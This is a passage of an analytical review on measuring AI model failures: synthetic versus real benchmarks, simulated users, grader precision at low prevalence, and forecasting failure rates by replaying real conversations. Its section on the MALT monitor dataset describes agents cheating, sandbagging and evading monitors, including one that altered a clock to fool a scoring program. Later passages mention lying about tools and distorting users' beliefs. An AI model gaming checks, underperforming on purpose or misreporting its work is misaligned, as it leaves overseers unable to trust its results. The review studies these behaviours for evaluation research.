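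Two researchers rated 50 real and 50 synthetic items without knowing which were which. They judged 93% of the real items and 91% of the synthetic ones realistic, and 92% and 96% valid, respectively. But the models generally scored higher on the synthetic items. Twelve of the 13 did so when deciding whether a description was complete, and all 13 did in the other two tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, scored 67.5 on real items and 86.4 on synthetic ones in the completeness task.

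The ranking changed mainly below the top. When the models were given the gap and only had to propose how to fill it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 took the first two places on both sets. But Kimi-K3 rose from 11th on real items to 4th on synthetic ones, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 5th to 12th because its score hardly changed (68.0 to 68.5) and most other models gained ten points or more.

When graders labelled items independently, their agreement (kappa) on whether a description was complete was 0.84 for real items and 0.92 for synthetic ones. Their agreement on the detailed category of the gap was 0.92 for real items and 0.85 for synthetic ones. Synthetic items were therefore easier to label as defective but somewhat harder to classify. Less certain labels on the real items might explain a little of the drop in score, but hardly all of it, since graders' agreement on the real items was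 high.

Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores for locating gaps in the synthetic items to those gaps being more explicit. But the sets also contain different mixes of gaps, with ambiguous procedures the most common type in the real items and missing procedures the most common in the synthetic ones. Comparing scores within each type of gap would help separate these explanations. The researchers also reconstructed the descriptions in the real items from papers and repositories with help from language models, so much of the wording may not be real, even though the gaps are.

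### Replacing simulated users with people

Some benchmarks are synthetic because a language model plays the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, with real people. The Carnegie Mellon team recruited 451 people, in three separate groups, to carry out the benchmark's 165 tasks, and ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the scoring script stayed the same, so differences in success came from the users.

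The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Conversations with the simulators were easier in several ways. Only 1.0% of messages from a GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29.0% of messages from people, and 49.0% contained polite wording, compared with 15.3% from people. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, so the agent did not have to ask for them.

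A lower success rate did not by itself show that a simulator was realistic. All four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users produced success rates below the human figure, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Writing in a more human style also did not guarantee more human results. Among the 16 simulators in the main results, GPT-4o came closest, by a narrow margin, to people's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, but its style score was among the lowest.

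Because both conditions used the same scoring script, its faults affected both. The script checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends in the expected state. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Participants are not always right, since a customer who receives a refund that company policy forbids may well report success. But the 63.6% measures how often the database matched the expected state, which may differ a good deal from how often customers get what they need.

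Nearly all of the study's results concern one agent, so it measures how scores change but not whether the ranking of agents changes. The study used a second agent to check whether the simulators stayed in the same order. Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders have people complete a smaller set of tasks and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Another limitation is that the participants were not real customers, but people paid to pursue goals the researchers had assigned.

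The choice of people also matters. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do τ-bench tasks. It grouped them by country, and Americans also by age, with about 40 people in each group. A single human success rate would hide any differences between these groups. In a small case study, *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), people and simulators playing office colleagues produced similar dialogues and outcomes. But the researchers had told the participants to act as respectful colleagues, which may have made them behave more like the simulators.

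### Customers who can walk away

Someone assigned a goal can't lose interest in it the way a customer can. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 production conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents acting for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the conversations. At up to three points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to that point and had it write the customer's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Both messages followed the same conversation, so the agent's earlier behaviour could not explain differences between them.

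The simulated customers showed more interest in buying than the real customers they replaced. In a sample of 374 conversations, simulated customers scored 0.40 of a stage too high on average when they replaced customers who never paid, and 0.09 too high when they replaced buyers. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent wrote "How much?" After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. An evaluator testing whether the agent respects a refusal would therefore have too few refusals to work with.

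Chen regards the contrast between buyers and non-buyers as the main result and argues that better prompting can't remove it. This argument is flawed because even a perfect simulator would show the contrast. The simulator's replies depend only on the conversation so far, whereas a real customer's reply also reflects intentions that affect whether the customer pays later. Suppose that after the same pitch, half of all customers write "busy" and never pay, and the other half ask the price and do pay. A simulator that wrote each reply half of the time would match these customers perfectly as a group, but its replies would show more interest on average than the non-buyers' and less than the buyers'.

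When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its error was +0.10 of a stage for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. If the two groups are weighted by their numbers in the full dataset, the average error fell from about 0.31 to 0.02. The instruction may therefore have corrected much of the simulator's excess interest, although an average near zero can hide errors that cancel out. Chen concludes instead that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. When Zhou and colleagues tried a revised prompt on 50 tasks, one simulator's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

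Chen's finding of excess interest under the ordinary prompt does not depend on the flawed contrast, and it was stronger when a model from another company did the labelling. Using one grader for both messages removes any error that depends only on the prefix, but not an error caused by style, such as reading every curt message as resistance. Chen is the sole author, and no person has checked the labels. Outsiders can rerun the analysis on the released statistics, but they can't check the labels against the messages because the conversations are private.

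### Natural and elicited outputs under the same labels

Researchers testing monitors can similarly replace elicited outputs with natural ones. MALT uses one set of labels for both kinds across 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, though its natural outputs come from METR's own test tasks, not from production. The best monitors caught 87% of the runs with cheating and 78% of those with sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs.

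The 9-point difference does not isolate the effect of elicitation. That would require natural and elicited examples of both failures, and MALT has many examples of only two of these four combinations. The cheating is largely natural because prompting models to cheat did not work well. The sandbagging is largely elicited because METR found no severe natural cases, and all of the prompted runs come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether the behaviour was natural or elicited is therefore almost inseparable from the type of failure, and partly inseparable from the model.

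The type of failure probably also affects how well monitors detect it. Cheating usually leaves evidence in the code, whereas an agent that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, may reveal this only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from the monitors, they became worse at detecting sandbagging but detected cheating about as well as before. The result for cheating is uncertain because few of the cheating runs had visible reasoning to hide.

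Editing the elicited runs may also have made them too easy to detect. Where an agent had written that it was "supposed to sabotage this task", the edited version says that it wants to. This hides the instruction but leaves an explicit statement of intent, which a monitor with access to the reasoning can look for. METR accepts that its figures may overstate how well monitors would do against models that hide their intentions better.

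Natural examples also have a selection problem, because someone has to find them. METR searched for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and used an automated classifier before reviewing the runs by hand. Failures that left none of these signs are missing from the dataset, so a monitor's catch rate measured on it may be too high. Monitors can also miss conspicuous failures. In one run, the agent altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the time its code took. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised its legitimate optimisations.

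None of the studies discussed here trains a monitor or a probe (a classifier that reads a model's internal activity) on elicited outputs and then tests it on natural ones, so they don't measure how much detection changes. An evaluator could measure this by training a monitor on elicited examples of a single failure, setting its threshold to flag 5% of harmless runs, and comparing its catch rates on new elicited examples and on natural ones. If the models and tasks were matched, the difference would be the loss from relying on elicitation.

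Natural examples for such a test are becoming available. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that severe overselling and severe evasion of monitoring or review each occurred in about 2% of sessions, which would be roughly 150 cases each in 8,600 sessions. An evaluator would still need to instruct the same models to oversell on comparable tasks and grade the results with the same rubric. The evaluator would also have to match natural and instructed examples separately for each model, because the sessions of different models came from different, non-random parts of the data.

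## Detecting signs of failure in ordinary traffic

METR's best monitors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs. Almost every response in ordinary traffic is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than there are failures. The 5% rate seems less serious on a dataset with more than a thousand failures.

### Why precision falls as failures become rarer

Suppose a grader catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The 95% is its recall, r, and the 1% is its false-positive rate, f. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are failures, and unlike r and f it depends directly on the prevalence, P:

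precision = rP / (rP + f(1 − P)).

On a synthetic set of 100,000 items, half of them failures, the grader catches 47,500 failures and raises 500 false alarms, so its precision is 99%. In 100,000 responses from ordinary traffic that include 20 failures, it catches 19 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 1.9%. Counting all 1,019 flagged responses as failures would overstate the prevalence by a factor of about 51.

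| Failures per 100,000 responses | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Flags per actual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| 8,000 | 7,600 | 920 | 89.2% | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 980 | 66.0% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 10.9 |
| 20 | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 50.9 |

Some researchers now adjust for the rarity of failures in ordinary traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict bad behaviour, reports precision at a prevalence of 8% because about 8% of real user queries are malicious, though it acknowledges that malicious requests are only a stand-in for bad behaviour by models. Serious failures can be far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The model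 presumably responds badly to only some of these messages.

Published precision figures can come from test sets with far more failures than ordinary traffic. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a method for detecting failed agent runs has a precision of 0.97 to 0.99, but 144 of the 165 runs were failures. The paper notes that no real deployment fails that often and that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates. Its main threshold allows the method to flag 10% of good runs. At that rate, if 2% of runs failed, precision would be at most 17%, even if the method caught every failure.

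A detector's measured precision also depends on the type of harmless items in the test set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs only, but 3.9% against "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are easier to mistake for attacks. For a grader that looks for broad delete commands, a developer's genuine request to delete a whole folder is a hard negative. If the synthetic set has no such requests, the false-positive rate measured on it will be too low.

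### Correcting the flag rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work back from the flag rate to the prevalence. The flag rate, F, combines true and false alarms, so F = rP + f(1 − P). Solving for P gives

P = (F − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders. In the example, F is 1.0188%, so P is 0.0188% divided by 0.94, or 0.02%, which matches the true rate.

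The estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes it greatly. If the rate in this traffic is really 1.1%, an evaluator who still subtracts 1% gets 126 failures per 100,000 instead of 20. If the rate is really 0.9%, the evaluator gets −86. An error in recall matters much less. If the grader really catches 85% of failures instead of 95%, the estimate falls only from 20 to 18.

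Measuring f precisely enough takes many labels. If people check how the grader handled 10,000 harmless responses, uncertainty about f alone gives the corrected prevalence a standard error of about 106 per 100,000, five times the prevalence. Reducing that error to 20 per 100,000 would require checking about 280,000 harmless responses.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same weakness. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If one more of those 32 people had tested positive, the corrected estimate would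 have been about −1%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the estimator often gives negative values and treats the test's accuracy as known. The standard error that Edwards and colleagues report does allow for uncertainty about accuracy, but the correction still relies on a false positive rate measured in only 32 people.

Pinterest faces the same problem when it measures how many views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system in which a language model labels a daily sample. They apply the correction when f exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate; in the example above, it is 98%. They estimate both error rates on random subsamples of the same traffic, since a conveniently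 chosen validation set may be easier or harder to label. They also sample risky-looking posts more heavily and then reweight the results, which yields more true violations per label without biasing the prevalence estimate. An evaluator of model outputs could do the same with responses that a lightweight monitor flags as suspicious.

Comparing two models introduces another error if the evaluator measures the grader's accuracy on only one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same error rates for both models biases the comparison when the grader's accuracy differs between them. Even a tiny difference can matter when failures are rare. Suppose both models fail 20 times per 100,000 responses, but the grader wrongly flags 1.00% of the old model's harmless responses and 1.02% of the new one's, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers.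 If the evaluator corrects both results using the old model's error rates, the new model will appear to fail about twice as often.

Having people read the flagged responses is often simpler. In the example, they would read 1,019 responses and find 19 failures without having to estimate f. This count is a minimum, because the twentieth failure is among the responses that the grader passed, which people would not read.

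### Signs in real conversations

People who write synthetic items usually put the evidence of failure where a grader can find it. Sheahan's examples from ChatGPT show that it can be harder to find in real conversations. In one, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. A grader without information about the assistant's abilities might accept any one of these promises, but the contradiction between messages exposed the false ones. In another, the assistant ended eight consecutive turns by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. A grader that scores single responses would pass all eight, because one such question is harmless.

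Other signs appear only in the user's reply. A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred, and the assistant, relying on out-of-date sources, confidently described a weaker one elsewhere. The user's repeated objections revealed the error, as the user's reply did in the deleted Excel data case.

User reactions can also mislead. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts feedback from public chats to train models, notes that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers refusals and poorly written prompts as possible causes of complaints other than model failure. A grader that treated annoyance as failure would penalise correct refusals, such as refusing to help with a crime.

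### Searching for unhappy users

Sheahan's study uses worsening user sentiment as a starting point for finding failures. Reasoning models, which she calls AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it and picked out those in which the user's mood worsened. They then considered whether something the assistant did might have caused the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

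Sheahan gives no absolute rates, so it is hard to tell how useful the signal is. Suppose sentiment worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching only the conversations with worsening sentiment would find violations about twice as fast as random reading. But 98% of the conversations examined would contain no violation, and the search would miss about 90% of all violations. An unhappy user may also make the judges more likely to flag a violation, and Sheahan doesn't describe a comparison in which they judged violations without knowing about the sentiment. Outsiders can't check either point because the conversations are private.

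As a sanity check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only conversation text, and their findings matched what users and OpenAI had already reported. GPT-5, for example, made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with tone. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects large, known differences, but weaker evidence that it detects the unknown failures the study set out to find.

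Sheahan tested the judges on a separate offline set that combined production traffic with conversations in which people had tried to provoke failures. The set over-represented problematic behaviour. Human experts supplied the reference labels, and each judge rated severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 matched the experts' severity ratings better than o3 did, and o3 did better than o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Sheahan attributes the higher F1 scores to better recall.

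On a set like this, the grader with the best F1 may not be the best one for ordinary traffic. The grader from the earlier example scores an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced set. A more cautious grader, which catches only 70% of failures but wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless responses, scores 0.82. In traffic with 20 failures per 100,000 responses, the first catches 19 with 1,000 false alarms and the cautious one catches 14 with 50, so their F1 scores fall to 0.04 and 0.33. Sheahan presents her comparison as a chart of overall scores, which can't show whether GPT-5 would keep its lead at real prevalence.

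Improvements measured on difficult conversations don't carry over exactly to production traffic. OpenAI reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised compliance with its guidelines from 27% to 92% on a set of hard mental-health conversations, an 89% reduction in non-compliant responses. It estimates the reduction in production traffic at 65%. On hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, a 61% reduction in non-compliant responses, and the production estimate was again 65%. Both hard sets correctly predicted the direction of the change. All of these figures are based on OpenAI's private data.

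### Harms that users like

A search for declining user sentiment will probably miss many failures that please users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one group of severe cases, Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

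Some users expressed regret later in the same conversation, for example after sending a message that Claude had written for them. Sharma and colleagues treat these cases as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The precision problem applies to this study too. The classifier found severe potential for distorting beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If it wrongly assigned that label to 0.05% of all conversations, about two thirds of the cases it found would be false alarms. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, and a rating of "severe" for a conversation that a person called "moderate" would count as agreement.

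Harm to third parties is also hard to detect from the user's mood. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user wanted help rewriting messages that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The method flagged the conversation because the messages described the user's own distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The method would probably have missed the conversation if the messages had been cheerful.

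### A mental-health chatbot in tests and in use

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a mental-health chatbot called Ash on published prompts and audited 20,000 of its real conversations, which are private. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and funded part of a fifth author's research. The paper states that its funders had no role in the analysis, although company employees helped develop the method and prepare the data.

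The researchers ran one set of 30 test prompts, covering self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, 100 times each. A language model judged 187 of Ash's 3,000 responses (6.2%) harmful. The rates for the six general-purpose models in the comparison ranged from 17.2% to 52.0%. On the ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave 4 harmful responses in 1,000, which rose to 100 in 1,000 when the researchers followed up with "This is for a presentation". Since each prompt ran 100 times, a single prompt that failed every time could account for all 100.

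For the audit, a language-model grader checked each real conversation four times for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury. Psychologists reviewed conversations that the grader had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. In the September batch, one flag was enough for review. This produced more false alarms than the reviewers could handle, so the December batch required three flags. The reviewers found three conversations about self-injury in which Ash had not offered crisis resources, and no such conversations about suicide.

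Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any automated verdicts. They found signs of risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. Under the stricter December rule, the grader had flagged those six and five others, so its precision was 55%. Its false-positive rate was only 0.8%, but its flag rate (1.8%) was nearly twice the true rate (1.0%).

The study therefore provides several failure rates with different denominators:

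| What counts as a failure | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 187 | 3,000 responses to risk prompts | 6.2% |
| No crisis resources | 3 | About 800 flagged sessions | 0.38% |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| No crisis resources | 0 | 600 random conversations | 0%, but possibly up to 0.5% |
| No crisis resources | 0 | 6 random conversations with risk | 0%, but possibly up to 39% |

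The 0.015% failure rate in use cannot be compared directly with the 6.2% in testing, because nearly all of the 20,000 conversations contained no sign of suicide or self-injury, so Ash had no opportunity to fail in them. If 1% contained such signs, as in the random sample, there were about 200 opportunities, and three failures would be a rate of 1.5%. That figure is rough, since it rests on six conversations and assumes that the audit found every failure. The 0.38% has a different problem, because many flagged sessions were false alarms and the threshold for flagging changed between batches.

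Better denominators would still not make the test and the audit comparable. The test counted harmful content from the bare model, without its safety classifier or crisis banner. The audit examined the whole product and counted missing crisis resources. Ash could give dangerous information alongside a helpline number and pass the audit, or respond harmlessly without a number and pass the test. To compare them, the researchers could run the test prompts through the whole product, then grade those responses and the audited conversations for both harmful content and missing resources.

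The random sample provides the most direct evidence about what the audit missed, but it is small. Finding no failures in 600 conversations implies a failure rate below about 0.5% across all conversations (with 95% confidence). Only 1% of conversations contained signs of risk, so Ash could fail in up to about half of those and the overall rate would still be within that bound.

The audit found language that a benchmark author would be unlikely to invent. One user had made up a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier was not triggered, but the chatbot still recognised the meanings and offered crisis resources.

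### Disagreement over labels

All of these calculations treat the human label as correct, but labels from production often record something else. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes work on secret scanning, which warns developers when they may have published a password or key. A closed alert is not necessarily a false alarm, because the developer may have replaced the exposed key, accepted the risk, or simply wanted to clear the alert. GitHub does not report how often closed alerts were mislabelled. It reports a 95% reduction in false positives on its offline dataset and recommends manual review for important or ambiguous cases.

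OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable in serious mental-health situations. If each clinician had called half of the responses undesirable, that would correspond to a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), the kappa between two experts rating 60 emotional-support responses ranged from 0.40 on the "Endorse" measure to 0.80 on "Soothe".

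*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found much worse agreement. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 model responses on eight factors. Their intraclass correlations, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, differing over how much risk to tolerate and how directive a model should be.

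Experts would agree far more often on ordinary traffic, since most of it is plainly harmless. But when failures are rare, even a very small labeling error rate can produce more false failures than real ones. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as a failure, then 100,000 responses with 20 real failures will yield about 100 false ones. Taking the majority verdict of three reviewers would reduce the 100 to less than one if their mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because reviewers tend to misjudge the same borderline cases. Dobi and colleagues found that the posts their system wrongly flagged usually came close to breaking the rules.

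A majority vote also hides disagreements of principle, like those between the psychiatrists. An evaluator can instead report two failure rates, one counting only responses that every expert calls a failure and the other counting responses that at least one expert does. If those rates were 5 and 40 per 100,000, anyone claiming that a new model had halved the failure rate would need to say which rate they meant.

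## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Searching production traffic reveals a model's failures only after users have run into them. Deployment simulation aims to estimate the rates of these failures before release by replaying prefixes of real conversations through a candidate model. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reported how accurate these estimates were.

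### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a ChatGPT user is comparing two mortgages and, in the fourth message, asks how much the cheaper one would cost in total over 25 years. The old model answers, and the conversation continues. The researchers later draw user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic, including this one. They keep the prefix, which here ends with the fourth message, and discard the rest.

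The candidate model then writes its own answer in an environment that imitates production. The researchers write X → Y when model X answers from prefixes in model Y's traffic. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers people who were talking to GPT-5.2. The rate r_c(X → Y) is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate of failure c once X is in real use.

Before counting known failures, the researchers run an automated audit of the new answers to look for unlisted kinds of failure. They add any important ones to their list and finalize a grader prompt for each category. They don't change the prompts after that, because new wording could move the observed rate toward or away from the forecast. The forecast for each category is the share of answers that its grader flags.

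After release, the researchers run the same graders on the candidate's real traffic. They check whether the list missed any important failure, whether the rate of each known failure rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones. In a forum post announcing the work, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations in general should be forecasts that developers score after release.

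The replay stops after one answer because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. The graders also label only the last response, so the study is a weak test of failures that build up over many messages.

### The data and the measure of error

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The forecasts of failure rates cover the last three launches.

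Each forecast covers 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded all 20, and for those nine it also read the candidate model's reasoning. For example, it needed the reasoning to grade "fabricated facts", which means that the candidate presents something as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

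The researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded conversations from business accounts, employees, the coding agent Codex and the API, as well as temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They applied the same filters to the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing the two can't reveal bias from the filtering.

To score a forecast f against an observed rate o, Williams and colleagues mostly use the symmetric multiplicative error:

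error = max(f/o, o/f).

For hate, the GPT-5.4 forecast was 25.1 per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 39.0, so the error is 39.0/25.1, or 1.55. A forecast of 60.6 would have had the same error, and a perfect forecast would have an error of 1. A ratio suits these data because the observed rates range from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, so a miss of 10 would be trivial for the most common failure but very large for the rarest. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers calculate the rate for K failures in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero failures in 200,000 responses therefore gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

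| GPT-5.4, failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 observed | Forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Forecast error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
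| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all forecasts. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. This measure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although underestimates are usually more dangerous before a launch. Twelve of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low, including eight of the 11 for disallowed content.

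These are also rates of flagged responses, so the grader's mistakes affect both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the hate grader wrongly flags 20 harmless responses per 100,000. Without those false flags, the forecast would be about 5 per 100,000 and the outcome about 19, and the error would be 3.7 instead of 1.55. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for earlier releases, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Outsiders can't measure the graders' error rates because the conversations are private.

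### Representative and adversarial samples of real traffic

The most widely quoted result is that deployment simulation predicted whether failures would become more or less common better than Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already had for nine of the disallowed-content categories. OpenAI reports the results of that test in its system cards, the documents about safety testing that it publishes with new models. Across the nine categories and three launches, deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was correct in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

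The 54% comes from Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company built it around production cases in which its existing models had not responded well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* contrasts real conversations with synthetic prompts and presents the 54% as the record of "standard tests". However, the 92% and 54% compare a representative sample of production traffic with an adversarial one, and neither figure measures how well synthetic examples predict failures. Williams and colleagues argue that Challenging Prompts should predict about as well as synthetic prompts would, since it at least comes from real use. That is a reasonable guess, but the study has no synthetic baseline to test it.

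Selecting prompts for past failures can distort a forecast even when every prompt is real. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A new model can do worse on the few requests where earlier models failed while improving on the much larger number of other requests.

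Extremism accounts for three of the five predictions in simulation's 12-to-7 lead on large changes. Challenging Prompts recorded no unsafe answer in that category from any of the four models, so it could not predict a direction. On the other ten large changes, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine. For GPT-5.4, the only launch that the researchers forecast without having seen the outcomes, each method got seven of nine directions right. Simulation's one miss on a large change was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 in replay but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 in production.

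Comparing forecast rates requires an extra step, because a failure rate on hard prompts has to be converted into a rate in ordinary traffic. For each category, the researchers fitted a line

log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's unsafe rate on Challenging Prompts and q is its production rate. They had three earlier models from which to estimate the two parameters. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line produced a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0. Simulation did better in six of the nine categories, but nearly all of its overall advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. In two of those three, Challenging Prompts had recorded no failures by GPT-5.4, so part of what the comparison shows is that the old test had become too easy.

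### Assuming that nothing changes

A cheaper forecast is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this, which means that they published the hypothesis and the test before looking at the results. For the test they scored each forecast p by

L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of failures in N production responses. A lower L means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising.

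They then calculated the difference in L between the two methods in each category. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so they reversed the signs in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured simulation at least as much as the observed average did. That happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study does not support the hypothesis.

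It doesn't show that simulation is worse, either. This scoring rule gives most weight to common failures. The average would have favoured simulation if it had excluded fabricated facts, where the forecast was less than half the observed rate. Simulation would have lost by more if the average had excluded lying about tools, where simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise.

Simulation's other summary figures are less impressive when compared with the same baseline of assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods. Williams and colleagues report a strong correlation between forecast and observed rates across the three launches (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but much of it comes from lasting differences between categories, since fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the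 observed rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

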